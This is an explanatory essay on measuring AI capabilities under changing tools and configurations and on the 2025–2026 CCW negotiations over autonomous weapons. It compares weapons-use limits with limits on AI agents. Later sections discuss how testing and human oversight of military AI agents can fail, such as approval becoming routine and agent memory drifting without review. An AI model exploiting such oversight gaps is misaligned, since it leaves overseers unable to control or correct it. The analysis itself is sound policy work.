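The programming test involved no tools or scaffold, so it doesn't show whether a scale keeps its meaning when an evaluator adds them. Agent benchmarks can't easily show this either, because newer models nearly always run in newer scaffolds. Among METR's longest tasks, only one later model had used a scaffold that earlier models had also used. A better experiment would run the same models on the same questions with and without a tool. It would need to include some questions the tool can't help with, so that the evaluator could check that the underlying ability was unchanged.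 *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with translated tests, where the language affects overall performance and researchers therefore struggle to find groups of equal ability to compare.

Scales for propensities may be even less stable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models agreed with both a statement about their personality and its opposite. In one of these studies, from 2024, rewording the prompt could almost reverse a model's personality profile. The 2026 paper uses a questionnaire built specifically for language models and still reports a gap between their answers and their behaviour.

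### Two equal profiles and one new tool

Suppose systems A and B have identical ADeLe profiles and each solves 30% of a set of data-analysis problems. An evaluator gives both the same code interpreter. Let u be the share of problems on which a system uses the interpreter and s its success rate when it does. If it still solves 30% of the rest, its overall success rate is

u × s + (1 − u) × 0.30.

| | System A | System B |
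|---|---|---|
| Success without the interpreter | 30% | 30% |
| Problems on which it uses the interpreter (u) | 90% | 50% |
| Success when it uses the interpreter (s) | 90% | 50% |
| Overall success with the interpreter | 84% | 40% |

The original profiles did not show this difference, because the test gave neither system a reason to use a tool. The interpreter could even lower B's overall score, which would fall to 25% if B succeeded only 20% of the time when using it.

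Adding tool use to the list would separate A from B here, but it would predict their results with other tools only if the skill carries over. In one case in Bulut's data, it may not have carried over. In a scaffold made by the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%, although GPT-4o had reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. Both models date from 2024, and such reversals seem uncommon. When Bulut compared pairs of models that had run in the same two scaffolds, the model that did better changed in only 2 of 15 cases, and the gaps were small in both.

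A profile can sometimes help predict which models will benefit from an addition. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), extra control software reduced unauthorised changes to records only for models that were already prone to making them. An evaluator who had measured that weakness beforehand would have known which models the software might help.

### Generality for a particular user

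All these profiles leave out who will use the system. Schellaert and colleagues propose "human-centred generality" instead. On this view, a system is general for a user to the extent that the user's own prompts get good results on a wide range of the tasks that matter to them. A task the system can do doesn't count if the user can't find a prompt that works.

For a user h and a model M, they add up the following product over all tasks t and prompts p:

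V = Σ P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × v(h, M, t, p).

P(t | h) is the probability that the user needs task t, and P(p | t, h, M) is the probability that the user writes prompt p for it. The last term, v, is how useful the result is to the user, after allowing for the effort of writing the prompt and checking the answer, and the harm a mistake could do.

Suppose that with a plain prompt, a model's usefulness is 0.8 for summarising a report and 0.2 for checking a spreadsheet. A detailed prompt raises the spreadsheet figure to 0.7. An editor needs summaries 80% of the time and spreadsheet checks 20% of the time, and an accountant needs the reverse. If both write plain prompts, the model's average usefulness is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the editor and 0.32 for the accountant. If the accountant learns to write the detailed prompt for half of the spreadsheet checks, the accountant's average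 rises to 0.52 with no change to the model.

This resembles the in-use average from the first section, but it is calculated for one person and counts costs as well as correct answers. It also addresses a complaint in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, an early study of GPT-3, that reports of a model's successes usually relied on hand-picked tasks and the best prompts. The exact wording of a prompt matters less for today's strongest models. Users now differ more in the tools they connect and the computing time they pay for, so a modern version of the formula should probably cover whole configurations.

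An ability profile is still useful alongside human-centred generality because it could help to estimate v for tasks that nobody has tried, but a profile alone can't establish how useful a system will be. A measure that varies from person to person is awkward for legislators, since a model can't be general-purpose for one customer and exempt for another. Schellaert and colleagues accept that evaluators may average over many users or use a fixed set of tasks and prompts, as long as they state which. An average over the public would hide how useful the system is to a rare attacker, but an evaluator could calculate V for the attacker's own tasks and skills.

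### Conditional profiles, ranges and partial retests

A conditional profile gives a separate set of values for each configuration. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers a reason to want one, arguing that ensuring a system works under all conditions may be impossible, and may be unnecessary if people can predict where it will work.

| Configuration of one model | Quantitative reasoning | Logical reasoning | Natural science knowledge |
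|---|---|---|---|
| No tools, 2,000 tokens | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| No tools, 16,000 tokens | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Search engine, 2,000 tokens | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

A buyer can read the row that matches the planned product. The highest values in each column here come from different rows, so a regulator who combined them to find the worst case would be describing a system that nobody has tested. The 5.0 for knowledge needs a note that it may apply only to facts the model can look up.

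Each configuration needs a precise description. A label such as "thinking on" isn't enough, because providers control reasoning in different ways. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic lets customers cap the number of reasoning tokens, OpenAI and Google offer graded levels, and Together AI has an on-off switch. One Google model still does some reasoning at its lowest setting. Reporting the number of tokens the model actually used would make the results easier to compare.

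A range can show how much a value might vary. Evaluators should separate the spread between repeated runs of one configuration from the spread between configurations, because users can choose the configuration but not how a run turns out. Estimating rare failures takes many runs. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and warns that this isn't enough to rule out unusual results in high-stakes uses. Even if all 30 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. A range can also be too narrow when the label omits part of the configuration. For repeat submissions with the same named model and scaffold, Bulut's 95% intervals contained the agent's measured ability only 58% of the time.

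After a configuration change, evaluators may be able to retest with far fewer questions. Bulut simulated an adaptive test that updates its estimate of the agent's ability after each task, then picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to that estimate. With 25 tasks, the test came within 3.2 percentage points, on average, of the agent's score on all 500, compared with 7.0 points when the score was estimated from the share of 25 random tasks solved. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller version of ADeLe gave nearly the same profiles as the full set.

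Such short tests depend on measurement invariance, meaning that task difficulties estimated from earlier systems must still hold for the new one. If a new search engine makes half of the tasks trivial, results based on the old difficulties will be misleading. The evaluator should include some tasks that look far too easy or too hard for the system, and run the full test if the results don't fit the old difficulties.

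Deciding what to retest is easiest when a change affects only part of a system. If an operator replaces one calculator with another, the evaluator can use the run records to find and repeat the tasks that used the old one. The evaluator can't narrow the retest this way after fine-tuning if Burden is right that its side effects are unpredictable. A reasonable compromise is to ask a few questions on every dimension, then fully test those where the value has changed by more than chance would explain. An agent that writes its own tools can use them before anyone retests the system, so its operator would have to test each tool before approving it or stop the agent from adding any.

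## How autonomous weapons policy characterises a system and then limits its use

A regulator may not need a full profile of a system if a short test can show which rules apply to it. Diplomats working on autonomous weapons have taken this approach. They start with a characterisation, which states the features that put a weapon in a category, and then add rules on where, when, against what and under whose supervision people may use it.

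The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts, which the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired from 2024 to 2026. Much of the debate is about how to apply international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties may fight an armed conflict. Its rule of distinction prohibits targeting civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify their targets.

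### The December 2025 draft

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), in its draft of 18 December 2025, characterises such a weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The draft had no legal force, and states had agreed on its wording only provisionally.

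This test depends on what the weapon does, not how it works, so a weapon can meet it without any modern AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of Harpy, which a crew can launch into an area without knowing where any targets are. Harpy circles, searches for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. It dives on a match, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting. Harpy therefore identifies, selects and engages targets, whereas a missile that flies to a building chosen by an officer only engages one.

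Under two notes in the draft, a weapon stays in the category even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets, such as the list of radars, and even if someone can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. A further note lets states change the characterisation later or exclude certain types of system.

The draft then sets out prohibitions, most of which restate existing IHL. States must never use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, that by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use lawfully. They also must not use one if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires in the circumstances. This second prohibition depends on the place as well as the weapon, so the same weapon could be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a city. The draft also prohibits states from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons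 that they can't use lawfully, except in the small numbers they need for training and countermeasures.

States may use other weapons in the category only with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists ways to achieve this, and the following table applies them to an invented mission for a radar-hunting drone.

| What the draft limits or requires | Invented order for one mission |
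|---|---|
| Types of target | Two listed models of air-defence radar |
| Duration | Two hours |
| Geographical scope | An area of 20 by 20 kilometres |
| Number of engagements | One |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself | The drone can't add radar models to its list |
| Timely deactivation, or a way to disable itself | The crew can call it off, and it shuts down after two hours |

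Such limits can reduce the danger without any change to the weapon. Suppose the drone mistakes a civilian transmitter for a listed radar an average of 0.05 times per hour for every 1,000 square kilometres it searches. The expected number of mistakes is 0.04 in a two-hour search of 400 square kilometres, and 0.64, or 16 times as many, in an eight-hour search of 1,600 square kilometres. The limit of one engagement also prevents a second mistaken attack. But the calculation holds only if the error rate in tests matches the error rate where the drone is used.

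In its 2023 report, the group had already asked for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. Digital Watch covers the report in *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

Other measures cover testing and review. Before deploying a weapon, and throughout its life where applicable, states should check whether international law would prohibit its use. They should test it, including with realistic simulations, so that commanders and operators understand what it can and can't do. They should also guard against bias in data and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

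States should carry out a fresh review after any modification that has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. New recognition software would clearly qualify. A larger battery might too, because a drone that can stay in the air for twice as long can reach more places. The draft doesn't define "significant", so each state would have to decide for itself. Under another measure, states should ensure that the weapon can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.

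### What changed by September 2026

The 2026 drafts were at first more demanding. By June, the text also required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Users would have needed to know in advance how the weapon would behave, and to be able to reconstruct and account for what it had done afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), called the requirement for predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

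All four requirements disappeared during the final session, which formally ended on 4 September but, according to Human Rights Watch, ran into the early hours of the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, describes nearly 15 hours of private revisions on the last day, after the organisers had switched off the UN's cameras and asked outside observers to leave. According to the *Post*, US and Russian diplomats removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

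The table compares the December draft with the adopted text.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Lethality | In the name of the category only | The system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life |
| When people have chosen the specific target | No explicit exclusion | The system is outside the category |
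| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States should refrain | Paragraph removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | References removed |
| Relevant law | International law, especially IHL | IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | Added in 2026, then removed |

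In den Bosch had deleted the paragraph on making and transferring weapons the day before. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, he explains that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

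Removing predictability and reliability from the text does not make unpredictable weapons lawful, because IHL still forbids indiscriminate attacks. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch also told a later meeting that the adopted text requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But the text no longer states which properties a test should establish. A state could now satisfy the wording with a general account of how its weapon behaves, whereas the June draft would have given other states grounds to ask for evidence that it behaves that way consistently.

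His summary also mentions measures for exercising human control but doesn't list them, so it doesn't show whether every limit from December survived. One of those limits, the clause on mission parameters, was still in the text on the last afternoon, when Türkiye said it did not read the clause as ruling out autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, that a person had authorised beforehand.

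### Where one weapon system ends

In den Bosch told the group that changing "functionally integrated" to "operating together" left the meaning essentially the same, but Sari doubts this in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A military weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. Under the older wording, the station was not part of the weapon system because the weapon didn't need it to function. The newer wording could include the station, at least if its data helped the battery find or choose a target.

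The difference matters more for networks. One drone may detect a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the closest launcher may fire. An hour later, a different drone, computer and launcher may do the same jobs. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination makes up the autonomous weapon system. He adds that, since the test depends on what a combination can do, sensors and software could count as parts of a weapon merely because they might one day supply it with data. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review new weapons for legality, so they might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

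States also disagreed about lethality. Israel and Greece wanted the characterisation to refer to lethal force. Belgium objected that this could exclude cyber weapons and less-lethal weapons, and Denmark pointed out that IHL's rules on weapons do not depend on whether they kill. Several states preferred to write only "force". The group adopted the reference to loss of life, along with a subparagraph on weapons used without killing anyone. According to In den Bosch, a system with the stated capability is therefore in the category whenever someone uses it, whatever the effect. A drone that could kill a radar crew would be in the category even on a mission against an unmanned radar. A device that can only jam radio signals would probably be outside it.

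### When people have already chosen the target

The hardest dispute was over which systems to exclude. The adopted characterisation excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or a specific group of targets, but not if they have only set a category of targets within which the system decides what to attack.

On 1 September, Norway tried to clarify the boundary with examples, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The table lists Norway's examples, with one added at the end.

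| What people have determined | In the category? |
|---|---|
| One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate | No |
| "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" | No |
| Enemy combatants A, B and C, in different parts of the battlefield | Yes |
| Any enemy tank in a given area | Yes |

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record on the last day that a "specific group of targets" meant a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. This fits Norway's convoy, but it is less clear whether it fits the three scattered combatants. Norway kept them in the category because they do not form a group in one place. Yet the personnel have determined each of them individually, so a state could argue that they meet the description.

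Under the exclusion, the same weapon can be inside the category on one mission and outside it on the next. A crew could order a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley on Monday, then assign it one particular tank on Tuesday, with the same hardware and software. This seems to conflict with In den Bosch's other statement for the record, that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose or primary function, because the drone is equally capable on both days. A sensible way to reconcile the exclusion with that statement is to treat the drone as an autonomous weapon when the state buys, tests and reviews it, and to apply the exclusion only to particular attacks. Otherwise a state could skip the testing by promising always to choose the targets itself.

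Israel defended a broad exclusion by arguing that a person who picks the specific target has already made the critical judgement. Sari reaches a similar conclusion from the legal duty to verify targets. He divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable the information is, deciding whether the target is a lawful military objective, and confirming that the object about to be attacked is that target. For example, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't show that the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than a civilian vehicle. People who choose the specific target can complete all four tasks before launch, but a weapon that chooses the target has to do the last one itself, and usually some of the others.

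Brazil and Norway thought that a person's choice of target should not be enough for the exclusion to apply. If a crew selects a convoy at noon, the convoy may have stopped beside a hospital by the time the drone reaches it at two o'clock, and the expected harm to civilians would then be greater. In den Bosch had suggested that people should also have to determine the moment of engagement. The United Kingdom preferred the wording "circumstances of engagement" and the United States preferred "timing of attack".

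China replied that weapons triggered by their targets have existed since the First World War, and that their operators never know the moment of engagement in advance. Making that knowledge a condition would therefore bring into the category many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. Singapore said that people can't determine the circumstances of an attack, because the weather or the enemy may change them, and proposed that they take the *anticipated* circumstances into account. Belgium feared that adding a condition would let more autonomous weapons fall outside the category. An extra condition makes an exclusion harder to meet, so delegates evidently did not all read the clause the same way.

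Each side's wording leaves the other's concern unresolved. A broad exclusion leaves out attacks in which the weapon must respond to changes in its surroundings on its own, although IHL still applies to them. A narrow exclusion brings simple weapons into the category, which makes the category's limits harder to justify.

### Whether people can make every legal judgement before launch

The ICRC and Sari also disagree about the purpose of limits on use. As Sari describes the ICRC's position, only people can decide whether an attack is lawful, and an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when they activate it. They must therefore be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, over the whole area and period of the operation. Tight limits on targets, time and place make this possible by reducing the number of situations people have to foresee.

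Sari objects that nobody can verify a specific target before the weapon has found it. If only people could make legal determinations, and only before activation, then no weapon that selects its own targets could ever be lawful, and the ICRC does not go that far. He sees three options for judgements that have to wait until after launch:

- The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, which is slow and defeats much of the purpose of autonomy.
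- It can make the judgement itself, but current systems can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage.
- It can break off whenever an attack would require a judgement beyond its abilities, which is technically the easiest option but makes the weapon less useful.

Sari's objection is strong where a weapon searches a large or crowded area. It is weaker for a short mission over a stretch of sea that contains only warships, where a commander could reasonably judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC's position permits roughly that kind of mission and few others, apparently by design. The option to break off would be hard to trust without evidence that the weapon recognises when to stop. The deleted words on predictability and reliability would have called for such evidence.

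### Longer descriptions of weapons

States can agree on a short test, but even this one took a great deal of work. The group argued for two years over whether to include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". It dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December. It also debated whether a weapon must perform all three functions to qualify, or only one. If all three are required, a manufacturer might try to avoid the category by giving a person a token role in one of them. Sari would keep only "select" and "engage" and treat identification as part of selection, since people and machines share both tasks in practice. People build the target profile and decide how close a match must be, and the weapon does the matching.

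Heather Roff's survey describes weapons in more detail, recording roughly 20 variables for each of 284 weapons, including functions such as homing, navigation and target identification. The data can show which functions are common and which weapons combine several of them, without anyone first deciding which weapons count as autonomous. But they give a commander no rule to follow, and a treaty based on them would require states to agree on some 20 boundaries instead of one.

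Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that official definitions differ on four aspects: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose. The CCW characterisation includes autonomy and the absence of human intervention. The ability to adapt appeared in the December draft only as something to restrict, through the rule on changing mission parameters. The group considered proposals based on a system's purpose but did not adopt them. Leaving purpose out makes the category harder to evade, because a state can't remove a weapon from it by declaring that the weapon was built for something else. It also makes the category wider, because a system built for defence or surveillance may be capable of more than its makers intended. Lundgren and Wood added a further framework to the academic debate in November 2026.

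In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues object that existing frameworks don't separate weapons that use modern AI from older autonomous weapons. They propose a definition based on how a system behaves. It covers weapons whose use of AI for targeting or battlefield decisions creates new risks, including unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments and weaker human oversight.

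Two weapons that Sari describes show why the distinction might be useful. Harpy compares radar signals with a stored library. SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, has a mode that learns the features of a type of target before a strike and looks for them in its sensor images. Both weapons select targets on those missions, so both meet the CCW's test. But SPICE-250 relies on visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones, and these could fail in ways that are harder to foresee, for instance if civilian lorries look like military ones. A behaviour-based definition could require more testing of SPICE-250. However, regulators would have to observe the weapon's behaviour before classifying it, whereas the CCW's test needs only a description of what the weapon does.

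### A database of capabilities

Conn, Assaad and Tessier make a more basic objection, that autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon. They propose a database of capabilities instead. Landmines and blinding lasers, which existing CCW protocols cover, are fairly distinct kinds of object. Autonomy is something that engineers can add to a missile, a boat or a gun turret, in different amounts and for different functions. Three invented drones show the difficulty:

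| | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it finds targets | Matches radio signals to a list | Recognises images | Recognises images |
| Who chooses the target | The drone | The drone | A person, from the drone's suggestions |
| Navigates without satellite signals | No | Yes | Yes |
| In the CCW category | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

Drones B and C are almost identical, yet the category groups B with A. If C's operator can switch off the approval step in a menu, C is arguably "capable of" attacking without human intervention, and so belongs in the category too. A database would record the image recognition, the navigation and the approval step as separate entries, and a software update that removed the approval step would change only that entry.

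A database would help most with testing, since an evaluator could look up a weapon's functions and check each one. It would be harder to use for prohibitions, which have to separate banned weapons from permitted ones. It would also depend on governments sharing information they normally keep secret. The December draft only encouraged states to voluntarily exchange their practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality. Before the final text was adopted, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. A public database might therefore contain little beyond what manufacturers already advertise.

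States could combine the two approaches, using the short test to decide which weapons need special rules and a list of capabilities to decide how strict the limits on each should be. "Context-appropriate" control already implies something like this, because a commander can hardly choose a suitable area or duration for using a weapon without knowing what it can do.

Neither approach fully covers software that only advises people. A program that recommends targets to an officer is outside the CCW category as long as the officer really chooses, and this includes a general-purpose AI model in a command system. The deleted requirement for people to review AI-identified targets would have partly addressed this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) had warned that states might be missing a chance to align their talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military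 AI.

### What the ICRC, the United States and Russia want

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing international humanitarian law. Before the September session, it endorsed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, because it might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or terrorists would acquire these weapons.

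The other addition would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them, and this can change quickly. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying only civilians by the time a weapon reaches it. The limit would compensate for a weapon's inability to determine how an object is being used, because the weapon would only have to recognise the type of object. The December draft had a similar limit, to "military objects", but the July draft did not.

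Russia argues that existing international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies fully to weapons that use AI and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. It also claims that autonomous weapons could reduce wartime harm to people protected by IHL.

The United States favours voluntary norms over a treaty. The Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) relays the *Washington Post*'s finding that several provisions in the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons resemble those deleted in Geneva. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September. The deletions may therefore reflect a wish to keep domestic policy flexible as well as opposition to international rules.

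Even states that joined the consensus attached conditions to it. Türkiye said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to human control set no standard beyond existing IHL. It also said that "must" in the text applies to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it does not accept every duty that the protocol's parties have. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes to the text, some of them fundamental.

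### The November 2026 Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the CCW's members endorse its text and decide what to do next at their Seventh Review Conference in November. Support for a treaty had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's voting members, a majority. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The two counts used somewhat different criteria, so the higher figure does not mean that 22 states changed their minds.

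A majority was not enough under the consensus rule. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the mandate's wording changed over the last two days. The mandate began as a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then simply an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

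The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after it is drafted whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty negotiated elsewhere, but it would not bind these two leading military powers unless they joined.

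## How far the weapons approach carries over to general-purpose AI

Diplomats working on autonomous weapons characterise a system first and then limit how people may use it. AI developers and civilian regulators often work in the same order, assessing what a model can do before deciding who may use it and with which safeguards. The table gives the author's own part-by-part comparison of the two approaches, using a coding agent as the example.

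| Autonomous weapon | General-purpose AI | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Characterisation: can it identify, select and engage targets without human intervention? | Capability assessment: what can it do within a stated budget? | Repairs 60% of a set of bugs unaided |
| Types of target | Tools, and what they can change | Can edit code but not the customer database |
| Geographical area | Permissions | One folder, no network |
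| Duration | Running time or token budget | Two hours |
| Number of engagements | Number of consequential actions | One proposed repair per run |
| An operator who can call it off | Authorised users who approve actions and can stop a run | A programmer approves each repair |
| Review after a significant modification | Retesting after fine-tuning or a new tool | New tests before an update goes live |

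The limits reduce danger in a similar way. Suppose each command the agent issues has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being damaging. The chance of at least one damaging command is then 2% in a run of 200 commands and 18% in a run of 2,000. Keeping the agent to one folder limits what a damaging command can destroy, but doesn't change those chances.

Limits on an agent also change the capability the evaluator is trying to measure. A shorter mission doesn't make a drone worse at recognising radars, but a smaller token budget can make an agent much less capable, as AISI's cybersecurity tests showed. The two steps are therefore harder to separate for AI than for weapons. Testing an agent with its limits in place shows what it can do while those limits are enforced, so if users or attackers can lift them, the evaluator also needs to assess the agent without them.

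### One function or an open list

The CCW characterisation covers a single function, attacking targets without human intervention. A general-purpose model is instead classified by its generality, which Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lists first among the "key functional characteristics" of such a model. A regulator who knows that a model fits this definition still knows very little about which limits it needs, because nobody can list everything that people might ask it to do. A commander, by contrast, can list everything that a radar-hunting drone may attack.

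A regulator could instead ask whether a system can cause certain kinds of harm. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) propose a definition of AI weaponisation that covers the deliberate use of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make such effects materially easier. It also covers any system with the "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended. A model that can design new pathogens would qualify, but a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not.

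This definition would cover small specialised systems that a test based on training compute misses. Gupta and Reddie give the example of models used by Ukraine's forces, which are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. However, the definition is hard to apply to general-purpose AI because it includes harm that a system could cause after "low-resource modifications", without saying how much work counts as low-resource. Since a little fine-tuning can bring out a hidden ability, the choice of limit could decide whether a model is in the category. A model that finds software vulnerabilities would probably qualify even if only defenders used it, so regulators would still need separate rules for legitimate uses.

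Control over later changes is also split among more parties. A state normally tests its own weapons, sets the limits for each mission and reviews modifications. With general-purpose AI, one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it, and a customer may connect the product to its email and files. The company that assessed the model may never learn about that connection. If the weights are public, it also can't stop anyone from making further changes to the model.

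### General-purpose AI inside a weapon

The weapons approach should fit best where armed forces give a general-purpose model one military job. Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, describes three possible benefits of doing so. Generative AI could help a weapon interpret a scene, such as by suggesting why people are running towards an object. It could also turn spoken orders into a plan and revise the plan when circumstances change.

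Each benefit comes with a risk that is hard to test for. A weapon might misinterpret an order and enter territory its commander wanted it to avoid. To use an autonomous weapon lawfully, people must be able to foresee its effects, control its operation and trace what it did back to those responsible. Boulanin argues that generative AI makes all three harder, because even its developers struggle to explain its behaviour and tests can't cover every situation in combat.

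He still concludes that generative AI mostly worsens familiar risks rather than creating fundamentally new ones. He therefore keeps the limits on targets, duration, area and scale that states have discussed in the CCW. He adds that developers should define and test a specific use case, and revalidate the weapon after every significant update.

A defined use case gives the system something like the single function that the CCW approach relies on, but the model keeps its other abilities, which an unusual order or a manipulated input might bring out. Boulanin's doubts about reliability concern models from early 2025, but testing every situation is still difficult. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) also recommends that armed forces test a specific system in a specific context. For example, a system for targeting at sea needs different tests from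 one for planning in a city. Callahan has a commercial interest in this recommendation because he works for Scale AI, which builds benchmarks of this kind.

### What military testers assume

In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing test methods could support promises like this. (Command and control is the work of directing armed forces.)

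The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind these methods about the system under test, compared them with the properties of AI agents, and found that all eight hold less well for agents. The examples in the table come from military scenarios the researchers invented.

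| What testers assume | How an agent can weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Similar actions can share a test | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main force unprotected |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors to consult |
| The set of tools and connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins the network after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Small early differences grow, so two teams get different plans from the same inputs |
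| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and the output doesn't show whether it used new intelligence or misread its orders |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Plans for supply, strikes and intelligence are each sound but assume different timetables |
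| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive so quickly that approval becomes routine |

The weapons approach does not account for changes caused by an agent's growing memory. The CCW's December draft called for a new review after a modification with a significant impact. But an agent that stores its own conclusions may behave differently after three months even if nobody has modified it, so nothing would trigger a review. Freezing the memory would keep the test results valid but remove the continuity the agent was meant to provide.

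Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of the methods and of agents, without running experiments. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the problems. The study is good evidence that the usual way of inferring behaviour in the field from test results has gaps, but it doesn't show how often an agent that passed its tests would fail.

### Claims that testers can still support

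Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. Narrower claims may be possible if the methods for testing them mature.

A military tester could assess whether an agent is fit for a bounded mission by declaring the agent's role and operating conditions, then testing a sample of those conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already do this for the roads, speeds and weather in which a car should work. The comparison with cars is imperfect because an enemy will try to create conditions that the testers left out.

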